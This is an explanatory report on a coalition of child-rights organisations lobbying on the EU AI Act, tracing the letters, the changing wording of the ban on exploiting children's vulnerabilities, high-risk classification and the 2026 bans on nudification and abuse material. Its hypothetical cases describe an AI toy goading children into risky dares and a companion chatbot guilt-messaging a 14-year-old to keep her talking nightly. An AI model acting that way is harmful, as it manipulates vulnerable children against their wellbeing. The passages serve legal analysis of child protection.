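# Child-rights organisations' joint statements on the EU AI Act

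## Who wrote the letters, and the draft law they addressed

Between May 2022 and June 2023, a coalition of eight organisations wrote to EU lawmakers about the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, then still a draft. 5Rights Foundation, a charity for children's rights online founded by the British peer Beeban Kidron, led the group. The other members were Eurochild, a European network of children's organisations; ECPAT International, a network against the sexual exploitation of children; Missing Children Europe; Terre des Hommes, an international federation for children's aid; the European Parents' Association; Mental Health Europe; and a research network on problematic internet use under the European programme COST. The coalition thought the draft took too little account of children, meaning everyone under 18. It wanted the law to name children's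 rights, and it asked for a workable ban on AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities, checks on systems that affect children, and enforcement that does not require a child to prove harm first.

### The AI Act and its path into law

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and sets different duties for each class. Article 5 bans a short list of uses, called prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) gives the example of "social scoring", the rating of people by governments or companies. Companies may sell or use high-risk systems, such as medical software or recruitment tools, only if they meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Some systems are subject only to transparency rules. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and certain AI-generated content must be labelled. All other systems, such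 as spam filters and AI-enabled video games, carry no obligations under the Act. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which chatbots run, but the maker's duties for most products still depend on the risk class.

5Rights Foundation's *AI Act faces pressure to deliver on children's rights* (2023) lists games, educational technology, search, social media recommender systems and chatbots among the main digital products that children use. Some educational systems are high-risk, but much of the rest of the list falls into the two lower classes, where the Act does not require companies to assess risks to anyone. This is why the coalition cared so much about classification.

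The Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers, then each had to agree a position before negotiating a common text. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022). Parliament's committees for the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE), which shared the file, adopted a draft mandate on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June 2023, and Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) praised the vote for its limits on biometric surveillance. Negotiations between the three institutions, known as the trilogue, began the same day.

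After three days of closing talks, negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) announced. Parliament approved it on Wednesday 13 March 2024, according to DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024), by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. 5Rights Foundation's *AI Act has potential to transform children's online experience* (2024) dates the vote to 12 March, but the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* has the debate on the Tuesday and the vote on the Wednesday, so 5Rights probably took the day of the debate for the day of the vote. The Council still had to give its formal approval, which it did in May, so the vote was not quite the "last legislative hurdle" that 5Rights called it. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, as JURIST's *EU artificial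 intelligence act officially enters into force* (2024) notes, and entered into force on 1 August. The bans were to apply after six months and most other rules after two years or more.

### The Convention and General Comment 25

All of the coalition's joint letters are based on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 treaty that sets out states' obligations to people under 18. All EU member states have ratified it. The treaty is older than the public internet and contains nothing about algorithms or online services. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, filled that gap on 2 March 2021 with guidance for states, *General comment No. 25* (2021). The Committee had consulted governments, experts and 709 children in 28 countries.

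General Comment 25 explicitly covers artificial intelligence, automated systems and data analytics. The Committee asks states to make the child's best interests a primary consideration whenever they regulate or design the digital environment. It also asks them to mandate child rights impact assessments, which examine how a law, budget or administrative decision will affect children, and to promote these assessments among businesses. According to the Committee, states have a duty to protect children from infringements of their rights by companies, and a company can contribute to violence against children through the design of its service even if it commits no harmful act itself. The Committee adds that digital technology affects children who never go online. 5Rights later gave the example of a system that allocates welfare payments to their parents.

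A general comment does not bind states as the treaty does. It is the Committee's interpretation of duties that states have already accepted, so the coalition could present its requests as things that the member states owed to children under a treaty they had all ratified. General Comment 25 already included impact assessments and a duty to regulate business, two of the things the coalition wanted most. 5Rights, the coalition's lead organisation, had helped to write the text it was citing to EU lawmakers. It chaired the steering committee for the drafting, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of General comment No. 25*, and supported the Committee for three years, according to its *Explanatory Notes*. The Committee decided the final wording, but 5Rights' involvement helps explain why the later letters fit General Comment 25 so closely.

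The Commission's draft already contained references to children that the coalition could defend. Recital 28 mentioned children's specific rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Convention, and cited General Comment 25 in brackets. (Recitals are the opening paragraphs of an EU law, which explain its purpose and help courts to interpret the articles.) Recital 16 stated the aim of forbidding AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities, and Article 9(8) told providers of high-risk systems to consider whether children were likely to use a system or be affected by it. 5Rights Foundation's first reaction, *AI systems that put children at risk to be banned*, described the draft as a response to General Comment 25. That is probably an overstatement, because only seven weeks separate the two documents and a draft law of this size takes far longer to prepare. The Commission more likely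 added the reference to a largely finished text.

### From the first feedback to the trilogue statement

The 5Rights Foundation at first worked alone. In August 2021 it answered the Commission's call for comments on the proposal with *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a short, mostly favourable paper. The paper called the provisions on children "ground-breaking" and urged lawmakers to keep them. Its main complaint was that the draft had no means of enforcing the bans in Article 5, and it promised to fill this gap with a framework for overseeing AI systems.

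5Rights Foundation's position paper *Children's Rights and AI Oversight* set out the framework in December 2021. Rebekah Tromble, a scholar of media and politics at George Washington University, had developed its four steps, in which a regulator examines what a system's makers wanted it to do, what data they fed it, how they chose and ran the model, and the system's outputs and effects on people. To do this, the regulator interviews staff, reads product documents and internal emails, analyses the code, and runs tests on the platform. The paper also included amendments to Articles 3, 5, 6, 41, 58 and 65 of the draft, ready for a legislator to table.

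The first joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Children's rights in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), followed on 9 May 2022. It went to the members of both Parliament and the Council. Neither had settled its position yet, so amendments were still possible in both. Kidron signed for 5Rights, and presidents, directors or secretaries signed for the other seven bodies.

Most of the content came from 5Rights' two papers. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on children's rights in the AI Act* presents the European networks as joining the charity in the letter, and the texts support this. The letter repeats whole sentences of the December position paper with little or no change, including the passage on the draft's "critical weakness", its lack of advance risk assessments for children. It also repeats the four steps, now called the "4i's": intentions, inputs, instructions and impact. In December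 5Rights had wanted every AI system likely to affect children classed as high-risk, but in the joint letter the eight organisations asked for a lighter assessment specific to children. The letter's closing plea to "re-establish the primacy of children's rights" reappears well after the negotiations, in a February 2026 letter to Parliament that Eurochild (2026) published.

When the second joint letter was sent on 7 March 2023, the Council had settled its position but Parliament had not. The eight bodies therefore addressed the letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Children's rights in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), to the members of the IMCO and LIBE committees, who were negotiating compromise amendments among themselves, as 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter to the EU* explains. The signatories had moved from making proposals to defending the protections in the Commission's draft. They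 wrote that Parliament's position must not reduce any of these protections, and pointed to Recitals 16 and 28 and Article 9(8) in a footnote.

In the other footnotes, the coalition backed eight amendments that members of Parliament had already tabled to Articles 5, 6, 58 and 65. 5Rights had drafted wording for those four articles and two others in December 2021. The overlap suggests that some members had picked up the charity's proposals, though article numbers alone cannot prove it.

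Five weeks later, on 12 April 2023, the coalition went public. Speaking for the whole group, 5Rights director Leanda Barrington-Leach urged members of Parliament to keep the provisions on children and strengthen their enforcement. The Brussels news service Agence Europe covered the appeal in *Ahead of Parliament's committee vote, NGO coalition calls on MEPs to strengthen*. The committees had planned to vote on 26 April but did not vote until 11 May. In *European Parliament's revisions of AI Act risk jeopardising child safety*, the 5Rights Foundation then accused them of weakening the protections for children that the Commission had proposed.

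The last joint document of the period, Eurochild's *AI Act trilogues*, is dated 14 June 2023, the day of the plenary vote and the first trilogue meeting. In it, the same eight organisations addressed those who would negotiate the law, namely Parliament's rapporteurs (the members in charge of the file) and the Spanish presidency of the Council. Spain would take over from Sweden only on 1 July, but it would lead most of the talks. The organisations' list of requests was shorter by then, and on high-risk systems it had narrowed to those meant to shape children's education or development.

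### For whom the coalition spoke

The coalition cited large numbers in all four joint texts without giving a breakdown. In May 2022 the signatories wrote that they represented "more than 2000 children's rights organisations as well as parents' and mental health" associations, and claimed to speak for about 200 million children, parents and mental health professionals in the EU. By March 2023 they were describing the 200 million as "EU citizens and experts". A month later they changed this to "EU children, citizens and experts", and counted the parents' and mental health groups as part of the 2000 rather than in addition to it.

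Eight bodies signed. Several are networks or federations, so the figure of 2000 is best understood as a count of their member organisations. Agence Europe was more exact than 5Rights when it described a coalition of NGOs "representing" more than 2000 organisations. Nothing in the letters indicates that the member organisations read or approved them. The figure of 200 million is even looser. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, of whom some 80 million are under 18, so the figure makes sense only if it includes the children and parents for whom these organisations work, most of whom have never joined any of them. It counts people with a stake in the matter, whether or not they support the demands.

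A later letter makes the first figure look less reliable. In November 2025, when the Commission was preparing changes to its digital laws, fourteen organisations signed 5Rights Foundation's *Children's rights must be safeguarded in the Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), which gives the figure as "more than 300 organisations in 41 countries", a seventh of the earlier number of organisations. 5Rights, Eurochild, ECPAT International and Missing Children Europe signed both letters. The absence of the other four founding members may explain part of the fall, but the later letter had more signatories, so the coalition had very likely changed how it counted.

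Save the Children, which is often linked with this campaign, signed that letter in November 2025. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) reports that it also joined a wider appeal on AI, coordinated by 5Rights, in July 2026. Its name is not on any of the joint texts of 2022 and 2023, and no statement of its own on the draft Act has been found from the years of negotiation. The closest is Pelastakaa Lapset's *Lausuntopyyntö* (2024), a submission by its Finnish member on Finland's national law for applying the Act. It is dated 4 December 2024, four months after the Act entered into force. Pelastakaa Lapset objected that the Finnish government had not assessed the bill's effects on children and had left the authority for children's rights out of its account of the bodies that protect fundamental rights. It cited General Comment 25 in support,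 as the coalition had done in Brussels.

Children's organisations were also missing from the best-known civil society intervention on the draft, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, which the digital rights network EDRi and nine other groups drafted and published on 30 November 2021. The text refers to 114 organisations, Statewatch's *EU* gave the number as 115 that day, and the list of signatories has 120 names. The signatories were mainly concerned with biometric surveillance, predictive policing, the use of AI in migration control, and rights of complaint for the people affected; children are mentioned in a list of marginalised groups. None of the coalition's eight members signed, nor did Save the Children. The signatories closest to being child-rights bodies are the World Organization for Early Childhood Education and the European Youth Forum.

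## The ban on AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that lead to harm. The Commission had already included this ban in its April 2021 draft, so the coalition needed lawmakers to keep it in a form that would work for children. That depended on a few phrases, which lawmakers rewrote at each stage of the negotiations.

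### Four versions of Article 5(1)(b)

In every official text, the ban covers AI systems that exploit a vulnerability of the people protected, "materially" distort someone's behaviour, and so cause harm or make it likely. The texts differ in the conditions they attach to each element.

| Text | Who is protected | Intent or effect | What harm | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | "a specific group of persons", by "age, physical or mental disability" | "in order to" distort behaviour | "physical or psychological harm" | "causes or is likely to cause" |
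| Council position, December 2022 | "a specific group of persons", by age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" | "with the objective to or the effect of" | "physical or psychological harm" | "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | "a person or a specific group of persons", by "personality traits", "social or economic situation", "age" or "physical or mental ability" | "with the objective or to the effect of" | "significant harm" | "causes or is likely to cause" |
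| Final Act, 2024 | "a natural person or a specific group of persons", by age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" | "with the objective, or the effect, of" | "significant harm" | "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" |

The change from "in order to" to "the objective, or the effect" makes the ban easier to apply. Under the Commission's wording, an authority would have had to show that somebody meant to distort behaviour. Few companies mean to distort children's behaviour. They want children to keep using a product, and any distortion is a by-product. Since the Council's version of December 2022, showing that a system has this effect has been enough.

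The change in the harm required for a ban is worse for children. The Commission and the Council would have banned systems that caused any physical or psychological harm, whereas Parliament's word "significant" excludes minor harm. The final text is broader in one way, because it no longer limits harm to body and mind. Recital 29, which explains the ban, also counts serious damage to financial interests, so the ban could cover a game that manipulates children into heavy spending. But the coalition was mainly worried about children's cognitive and emotional development, where damage is often gradual and hard to measure, and the higher threshold weakens their protection from it. The Council's addition of "reasonably" before "likely" probably matters less.

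### What the coalition asked for

None of the four versions mentions children. The Commission's article used only the word "age", which also covers older people, while Recital 16 and the explanatory memorandum referred to children. In August 2021, 5Rights Foundation called the clause "highly welcome" but asked for a specific reference to children in the article itself. The request was modest, since "age" already includes children, but it had a legal purpose because a recital is not binding on its own.

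The coalition's second joint letter, in March 2023, backed amendment 1176, which would have extended the ban to systems that "may be reasonably foreseen" to exploit children's vulnerabilities. A company would then have been responsible for effects it should have anticipated as well as those it intended. The Council's text of December 2022 was already wider in this respect, because it covered effects whether or not anyone had foreseen them.

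When Parliament's committees agreed their own wording in May, they too accepted "effect" but raised the harm threshold. 5Rights Foundation responded that Parliament had replaced the Commission's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities with "a more general one", with a threshold "so high as to be meaningless". The first complaint is partly unfair, because the Commission's article was general too. But Parliament had also removed children from the recital, leaving "age" as the only reference to them. The adopted text on EUR-Lex shows only the old and new wording, without explanations. The most likely reason for the change is that members wanted to protect more people, such as those in debt or with a known tendency to gamble, and saw no need to single out one group.

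Some harms to children are significant on any reading, as the example below shows, so calling the threshold "meaningless" goes too far. The criticism is stronger for psychological harm that develops slowly.

In the trilogue statement that Eurochild published, the coalition again asked negotiators to state explicitly that the ban protects children as a specific group, and to make sure the threshold, conditions and burden of proof took account of children's needs. The negotiators did neither in the article. They kept Parliament's "significant harm" and the Council's "reasonably likely", the stricter wording in each case. Recital 29 lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of vulnerable groups, but not children.

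### Applying the final test to a toy and a chatbot

Suppose a company sells a talking toy for six-year-olds that runs on a language model. The toy gives the child dares, rewards each completed dare with points and praise, and makes the next one harder, until the child is climbing bookshelves.

The company is the provider, and the ban applies as soon as it puts the toy on the market. An authority must then show that the toy exploits a vulnerability due to age, not just that a child plays with it. The toy's reward scheme works because six-year-olds judge danger poorly and strongly want approval. The authority must also show that the toy distorts behaviour. The company may reply that it only wanted to entertain. That might have been a good defence under the 2021 wording, but it fails under the final text because the toy's effect is to make children climb. Recital 29 leaves a narrower defence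 if the distortion comes from outside factors the company could not reasonably foresee or control, such as an older brother who makes up dares and passes them off as the toy's.

The remaining condition is significant harm. A fall from a bookshelf meets it, because it can break an arm or fracture a skull. The authority can act before an accident happens, since the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely, and it does not have to prove that the company intended harm.

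A companion chatbot is a harder case. Suppose a 14-year-old girl talks to one for hours every night, and whenever she tries to leave, it sends messages about how lonely it will be without her. Lonely adults respond to such messages too, so the provider will argue that the system exploits loneliness, not age. The authority would need evidence that teenagers are more susceptible. No single conversation does significant damage, but months of lost sleep and withdrawal from friends might. Recital 29 explicitly includes harm that accumulates over time, so the law allows such a case. The harm would still be hard to prove, because the girl may have been unhappy before she opened the app, and the provider holds most of the relevant records.

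Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, does not depend on age and might suit the chatbot better. Unlike Article 5(1)(b), however, it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

### How the Commission reads the ban

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on all the prohibited practices then in the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means, but national authorities will probably start from the guidelines when they interpret it.

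5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* welcomed the guidelines. According to 5Rights, they apply the ban to everyone under 18 in light of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and recognise the dangers of addictive design, chatbots that imitate human contact, and harm that builds up over time. The guidelines largely support this reading. They count children among those protected on grounds of "age", which the coalition did not get in the article itself. One example, similar to the toy above, is an AI toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges for digital rewards. Another is a game that studies each child's behaviour and times its rewards to produce compulsive play. In judging whether harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, cumulative effect and duration, and how vulnerable the person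 is. It accepts that a risk tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

5Rights' summary of the guidelines on chatbots is a little stronger than the original. According to 5Rights, the guidelines describe systems that mimic human interaction as "particularly harmful to children". The Commission says that a system with human-like emotional responses can exploit children by encouraging an unhealthy attachment. A companion chatbot does not break the law merely by being friendly, and the authority would still have to check every element of the test.

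5Rights also claims that the guidelines "integrate a number of key provisions proposed by 5Rights". It may well have influenced them, but this is its own account, and the Commission had consulted many other organisations before publishing them. Lawmakers had already included at least one of the points on 5Rights' list, accumulated harm, in Recital 29.

The charity still objected that the Act itself does not require companies to design AI with children's best interests in mind, and that it mostly treats children as direct users. Article 5(1)(b) goes slightly further, because it also covers harm to "another person". If a system exploits a parent's poverty and the child suffers significant harm as a result, the ban can apply even though the child never used the system. The ban does not cover cases where an automated decision harms a child without distorting anyone's behaviour.

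### Inferring emotions in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the 2024 Act also affects children directly, by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The coalition's June 2023 statement did not ask for this, but Parliament had added a ban on emotion recognition to its position. In a note to member states on 24 November 2023, the Spanish presidency proposed accepting the ban only in those two settings and treating other emotion recognition as high-risk (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The final Act takes this approach. A school therefore may not use cameras to work out which pupils are bored, but this ban does not cover a toy that infers a child's emotions from their face at home.

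The ban has an exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. This particularly worries 5Rights Foundation, which argues that systems designed for therapeutic use could bring intrusive surveillance into schools. A supplier could present a tool for monitoring attention as one for monitoring wellbeing, but the Commission's guidelines make that difficult. In them, the Commission interprets the exception narrowly and does not accept general monitoring of stress or wellbeing as a medical reason. It also interprets the ban narrowly, as covering only inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices or heart rate. On this reading, a school may use software that guesses a pupil's mood from typed messages without breaching Article 5(1)(f). This is arguably a larger gap than the exception, because children increasingly talk to chatbots in writing.

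### The two bans added in 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), the first amendment to the AI Act, added two prohibited practices to Article 5. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, but the new bans did not apply until 2 December.

Point (ba) concerns "nudification" apps and similar systems. It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, if they have not explicitly consented. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it. It has no exception for consent and does not require an identifiable child. INHOPE, a network of 58 hotlines that work to get this material taken off the internet, explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that generative tools can produce it without starting from a photograph of any real child. The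 ban allows lawful police work and compliance testing.

Providers can break either ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended to produce the forbidden material. The second is to offer a general image generator without reasonable and adequate safeguards, if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the system from producing the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

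The amendment's recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood in the specific case. A provider whose filter fails as soon as a user rewords the request risks breaching the ban. If someone has to retrain the model to get round the filter, the provider is probably not in breach, but under the recitals it should still take reasonable corrective measures once it learns of the problem.

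A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system in order to make the material. Accidental output is not a breach, and nor is lawful use of a system that lacks safeguards. Since the Act defines deployers as professional users, a pupil who uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image is not a deployer. The ban applies to the app's provider, while national law still governs the pupil's conduct.

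Unlike Article 5(1)(b), these bans do not require an authority to show that anyone exploited a vulnerability or distorted behaviour. They also set no threshold of harm, because lawmakers treated the material itself as the harm. An inspector can examine what the system is for, test whether it produces the material, and assess the safeguards, without evidence of how a particular child behaved over several months. The child is the person depicted and often not a user of the system. The reference to what is "reasonably foreseeable" recalls wording that the coalition supported for Article 5(1)(b) in March 2023, but which was not included in that article.

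In *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*, 5Rights Foundation claims part of the credit for the ban. It points to a joint letter of February 2026 that asked lawmakers to ban nudifying systems and to make providers prevent such content. The result matches both requests, but much stronger pressure came from elsewhere. When negotiators reached their deal on 7 May, the news agency AFP linked it to worldwide outrage that year over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot (*European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The politicians in charge spoke of women as much as of children. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, described the victims in a statement as "a schoolgirl, a colleague, a mother, a daughter" (quoted in Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The letter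 may have helped with the details, but some kind of ban was likely without it.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, the same as for the other prohibited practices. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the bans. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how it interprets them. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

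A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The Commission has used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to question the companies through which people find such tools. It has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of these apps, and specifically about downloads by minors.

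## Children's rights in the text, and which systems must be checked for children

The coalition wanted the AI Act to recognise children's rights and to require checks on AI systems that affect children. Lawmakers kept the Commission's wording on children's rights almost unchanged. They required checks on far fewer systems than the coalition asked for, and in July 2026 they postponed most of those checks.

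### Recognition in the recitals

Recital 28 of the 2021 draft, which contained the references to the Convention and General Comment 25, listed the rights that matter when lawmakers decide whether a system is high-risk. In the final Act this passage is in *Recital 48*. The list of general rights has grown and now includes education, but the wording on children is nearly the same. (The Act still has a Recital 28, but as the European Commission's *Recital 28* page shows, it now explains the bans.)

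A recital creates no duty, so a company that ignores General Comment 25 does not break the law by doing so. The Commission could still cite Recital 48 to support adding a new kind of educational software to the high-risk list, since Article 7 lets it add new uses within the areas already listed. A court deciding what counts as harm to a child could also turn to General Comment 25, because the recital refers to it.

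After Parliament's vote in 2024, Nomisha Kurian, a researcher in digital sociology at Cambridge, wrote that the Act's level of attention to children "was not present in initial drafts", and inferred that policymakers had responded to child-rights groups. Kurian's evidence was a "Recital 28a", but it has the same wording as Recital 28 of the Commission's first draft. 5Rights Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act Feedback on European Commission proposal COM/2021/206 final* quoted that wording in August 2021 and called it "critical" to keep the draft's provisions on children. Leiden Law Blog's *The draft AI Act and children* also credits the original proposal with paying particular attention to children.

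The number 28a probably comes from Parliament's 2023 version, which split the old recital in two, so an old passage may have looked new. Kurian also said the advocates asked for explicit confirmation that the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects children. The negotiators did not put that confirmation in the Act.

The coalition was therefore mostly defending recognition of children's rights that was already in the text. It had reason to worry, since Parliament removed children from the recital on the ban, but neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have wanted to delete the reference to the Convention.

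### How the demand on high-risk systems narrowed

The coalition's other demand would have cost companies much more, and it changed with every letter.

In December 2021, 5Rights Foundation wanted the law to require advance risk assessments to identify which systems were high-risk for children. Failing that, it wanted all systems "likely to interact with or impact on children" to be high-risk by default, and it drafted a new Article 6(2) to do this. Providers of these systems would then have had to meet every high-risk requirement, including those on data quality and human oversight.

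In their joint letter of May 2022, the eight organisations covered the same systems but asked less of providers. They wanted a child rights impact assessment and, "if necessary", measures to reduce the risks it found. They said this process could cover only risks to children, without the general risk management required for high-risk systems. The provider of a homework app, for example, would have had to assess what the app does with a child's data, whether it pushes the child to buy things, and whether it works for children with disabilities. *How the EU Safeguards Children's Rights in the Digital Environment* (2025), a chapter on EU digital law by legal scholars, advises that such assessments cover the full range of children's rights together, because the rights affect one another. A strict content filter, for instance, protects a child from harmful material but may also block information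 about sexual health.

By March 2023 the coalition was asking for full high-risk status again, but for a smaller group of systems. In their letter to the committees, the organisations backed amendment 1454 and asked for the category to include systems "likely to impact on children's safety or personal development". In the June statement that Eurochild published, they asked for it to include only systems "intended" to shape children's education or their cognitive and emotional development.

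Replacing "likely" with "intended" was the largest concession. In a footnote to the 2022 letter, published by 5Rights Foundation, the same organisations had called it "particularly important" not to limit protection to systems intended for children. They argued that such a limit would leave out the great majority of the systems children use.

They probably made the concession because the narrower wording was more likely to be adopted. According to *How the EU Safeguards Children's Rights in the Digital Environment*, the draft report of Parliament's two lead committees had included a similar category. Amendment 289 in that draft would have made systems high-risk if they were intended for use by children in ways that significantly affect their personal development, including through personalised education. The committees had dropped the category by May 2023, when 5Rights Foundation complained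 that members had "failed to retain" systems likely or even intended to affect children's development. The June statement was an attempt to restore it, but the final list of high-risk uses has no category for children's development.

### Would "likely" have covered everything?

The obvious objection to the broader wording is that it would have covered most consumer AI. The coalition's own figures support this objection. In the March 2023 letter, published by 5Rights Foundation, the coalition said that one in three users of digital products and services was under 18.

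The coalition had already explained in its 2022 footnote that a system is "likely" to interact with children only if this is more probable than not. That depends on whether the content and design appeal to children, and on any measures the company takes to keep them out. The company would not have to check anyone's age or monitor its users. The coalition cited the British data protection regulator's code for online services, which already used a similar test, and offered the OECD's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" as an alternative.

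This answers the worry about privacy better than the worry about numbers. The test would exempt a tax program for accountants, but probably not a search engine, a photo editor or a popular chatbot, because children are almost certain to use them. The words "impact on" would also cover systems that no child uses, such as software that allocates welfare payments to parents.

The lighter assessment was a better answer because a law can apply a short check to thousands of products, while applying the full high-risk requirements to all of them would be very expensive. When the coalition went back to asking for full high-risk status in 2023, it could no longer use this argument and had to narrow the scope instead.

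### What the final Act requires

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses by area, including four in education: deciding who is admitted to a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A program that drafts lesson plans or translates letters to parents is not on the list, although Kurian wrote that the annex makes "all uses of AI in education" high-risk. Other entries protect children who never use the system. For example, software that a public authority uses to decide whether a family qualifies for benefits is high-risk.

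A provider can still argue that its product is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. Article 6(3), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself, but must document it and register the system. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so most software that scores individual pupils will remain high-risk.

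Providers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Article 9(8) of the draft required them to give "specific consideration" to whether the system was "likely to be accessed by or have an impact on children". Under Article 9(9) of the final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must consider whether the system, "in view of its intended purpose", is likely to have an "adverse impact" on under-18s.

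The new wording is clearer about age, which partly makes up for the lack of the definition of "child" that 5Rights had wanted in Article 3. It is weaker in other respects, because a child's mere access to a system no longer matters and the provider starts from the purpose it has chosen itself. This is a loss, because in 2021 5Rights particularly welcomed the words "likely to be accessed", on the grounds that few technologies are intended for children.

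Article 9 partly makes up for this by also requiring providers to evaluate risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of this term as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If teenagers can be expected to use a high-risk system made for adults, the provider should take that into account. But Article 9 applies only to systems that are already high-risk.

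The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which was not in the Commission's draft, is the closest equivalent to the coalition's child rights impact assessment. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must describe how they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm those people, and what the deployer will do if that harm occurs. Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the duty falls mainly on public authorities and on companies that use AI for credit scoring and certain kinds of insurance.

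Under Article 27, a state school would have to name its pupils among the people affected, and could hardly do the assessment properly without thinking about children. But the article does not mention children or require anyone to work through the rights in the Convention. It also places the duty on the deployer, in this case a school that can decide how to use a system but can rarely change how it works. The coalition wanted an assessment of the product itself.

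### One pupil, two systems

Suppose a state school uses an AI system to mark a 15-year-old boy's exams. In the evenings he asks a general chatbot to explain his physics homework and tells it how much he dreads the next exam.

The exam-scoring system is high-risk because its provider sells it to evaluate learning. Once the rules apply, the provider must manage the risks to under-18s, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, design the system so a person can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. The school must have a competent person supervise the marking, tell pupils that it uses the system, and assess the system's effects on their rights.

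Smuha notes that the chatbot's provider has only the transparency duties of disclosure and labelling. The maker of the underlying model has separate obligations, but the Act does not require the provider to assess how the chatbot affects a 15-year-old, even one who spends more time with it in a week than with the exam system in a year.

The difference comes from the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A company cannot advertise a chatbot as an exam marker and then deny in the small print that it is one. But if it offers the chatbot as an assistant for everyone, the chatbot does not become high-risk however many children use it.

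One argument for this rule is that the provider knows what it built a product for but cannot know everything people will do with it. Another is that the exam system makes a judgment that can shape the boy's future and that he cannot avoid, while he can close the chatbot. The option to close the chatbot is a weaker argument for children than for adults, and the coalition was concerned about products that make it hard for children to stop using them.

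If a teacher pastes the boy's essay into the chatbot and asks for a grade, the school could become responsible for a product it did not build and cannot inspect. Under Article 25, whoever changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot company would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

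Some chatbots must be checked under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to children's rights, as *How the EU Safeguards Children's Rights in the Digital Environment* explains. The assessment covers any chatbot built into one of these services, whatever the chatbot's intended purpose.

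### The two letters on the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed changes to the high-risk rules before most of them applied. On 17 November 2025, two days before the Commission published its plans, fourteen organisations and four experts sent a letter, which 5Rights Foundation published. The European Parliament's cross-party group on children's rights backed it. The organisations wrote that delaying key parts of the AI Act, or opening loopholes for training AI on children's data, would be an "unacceptable betrayal" of the EU's commitments.

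The next letter, Eurochild's *Children's Rights in the Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), went to the IMCO and LIBE committees on 23 February 2026. The signatories described themselves as more than 80 organisations and experts, which matches the list of 70 organisations and 14 individuals. They include 5Rights, Eurochild, Mental Health Europe, Missing Children Europe and the children's ombudspersons of Croatia and Luxembourg. Save the Children, which had signed in November, is not on the list.

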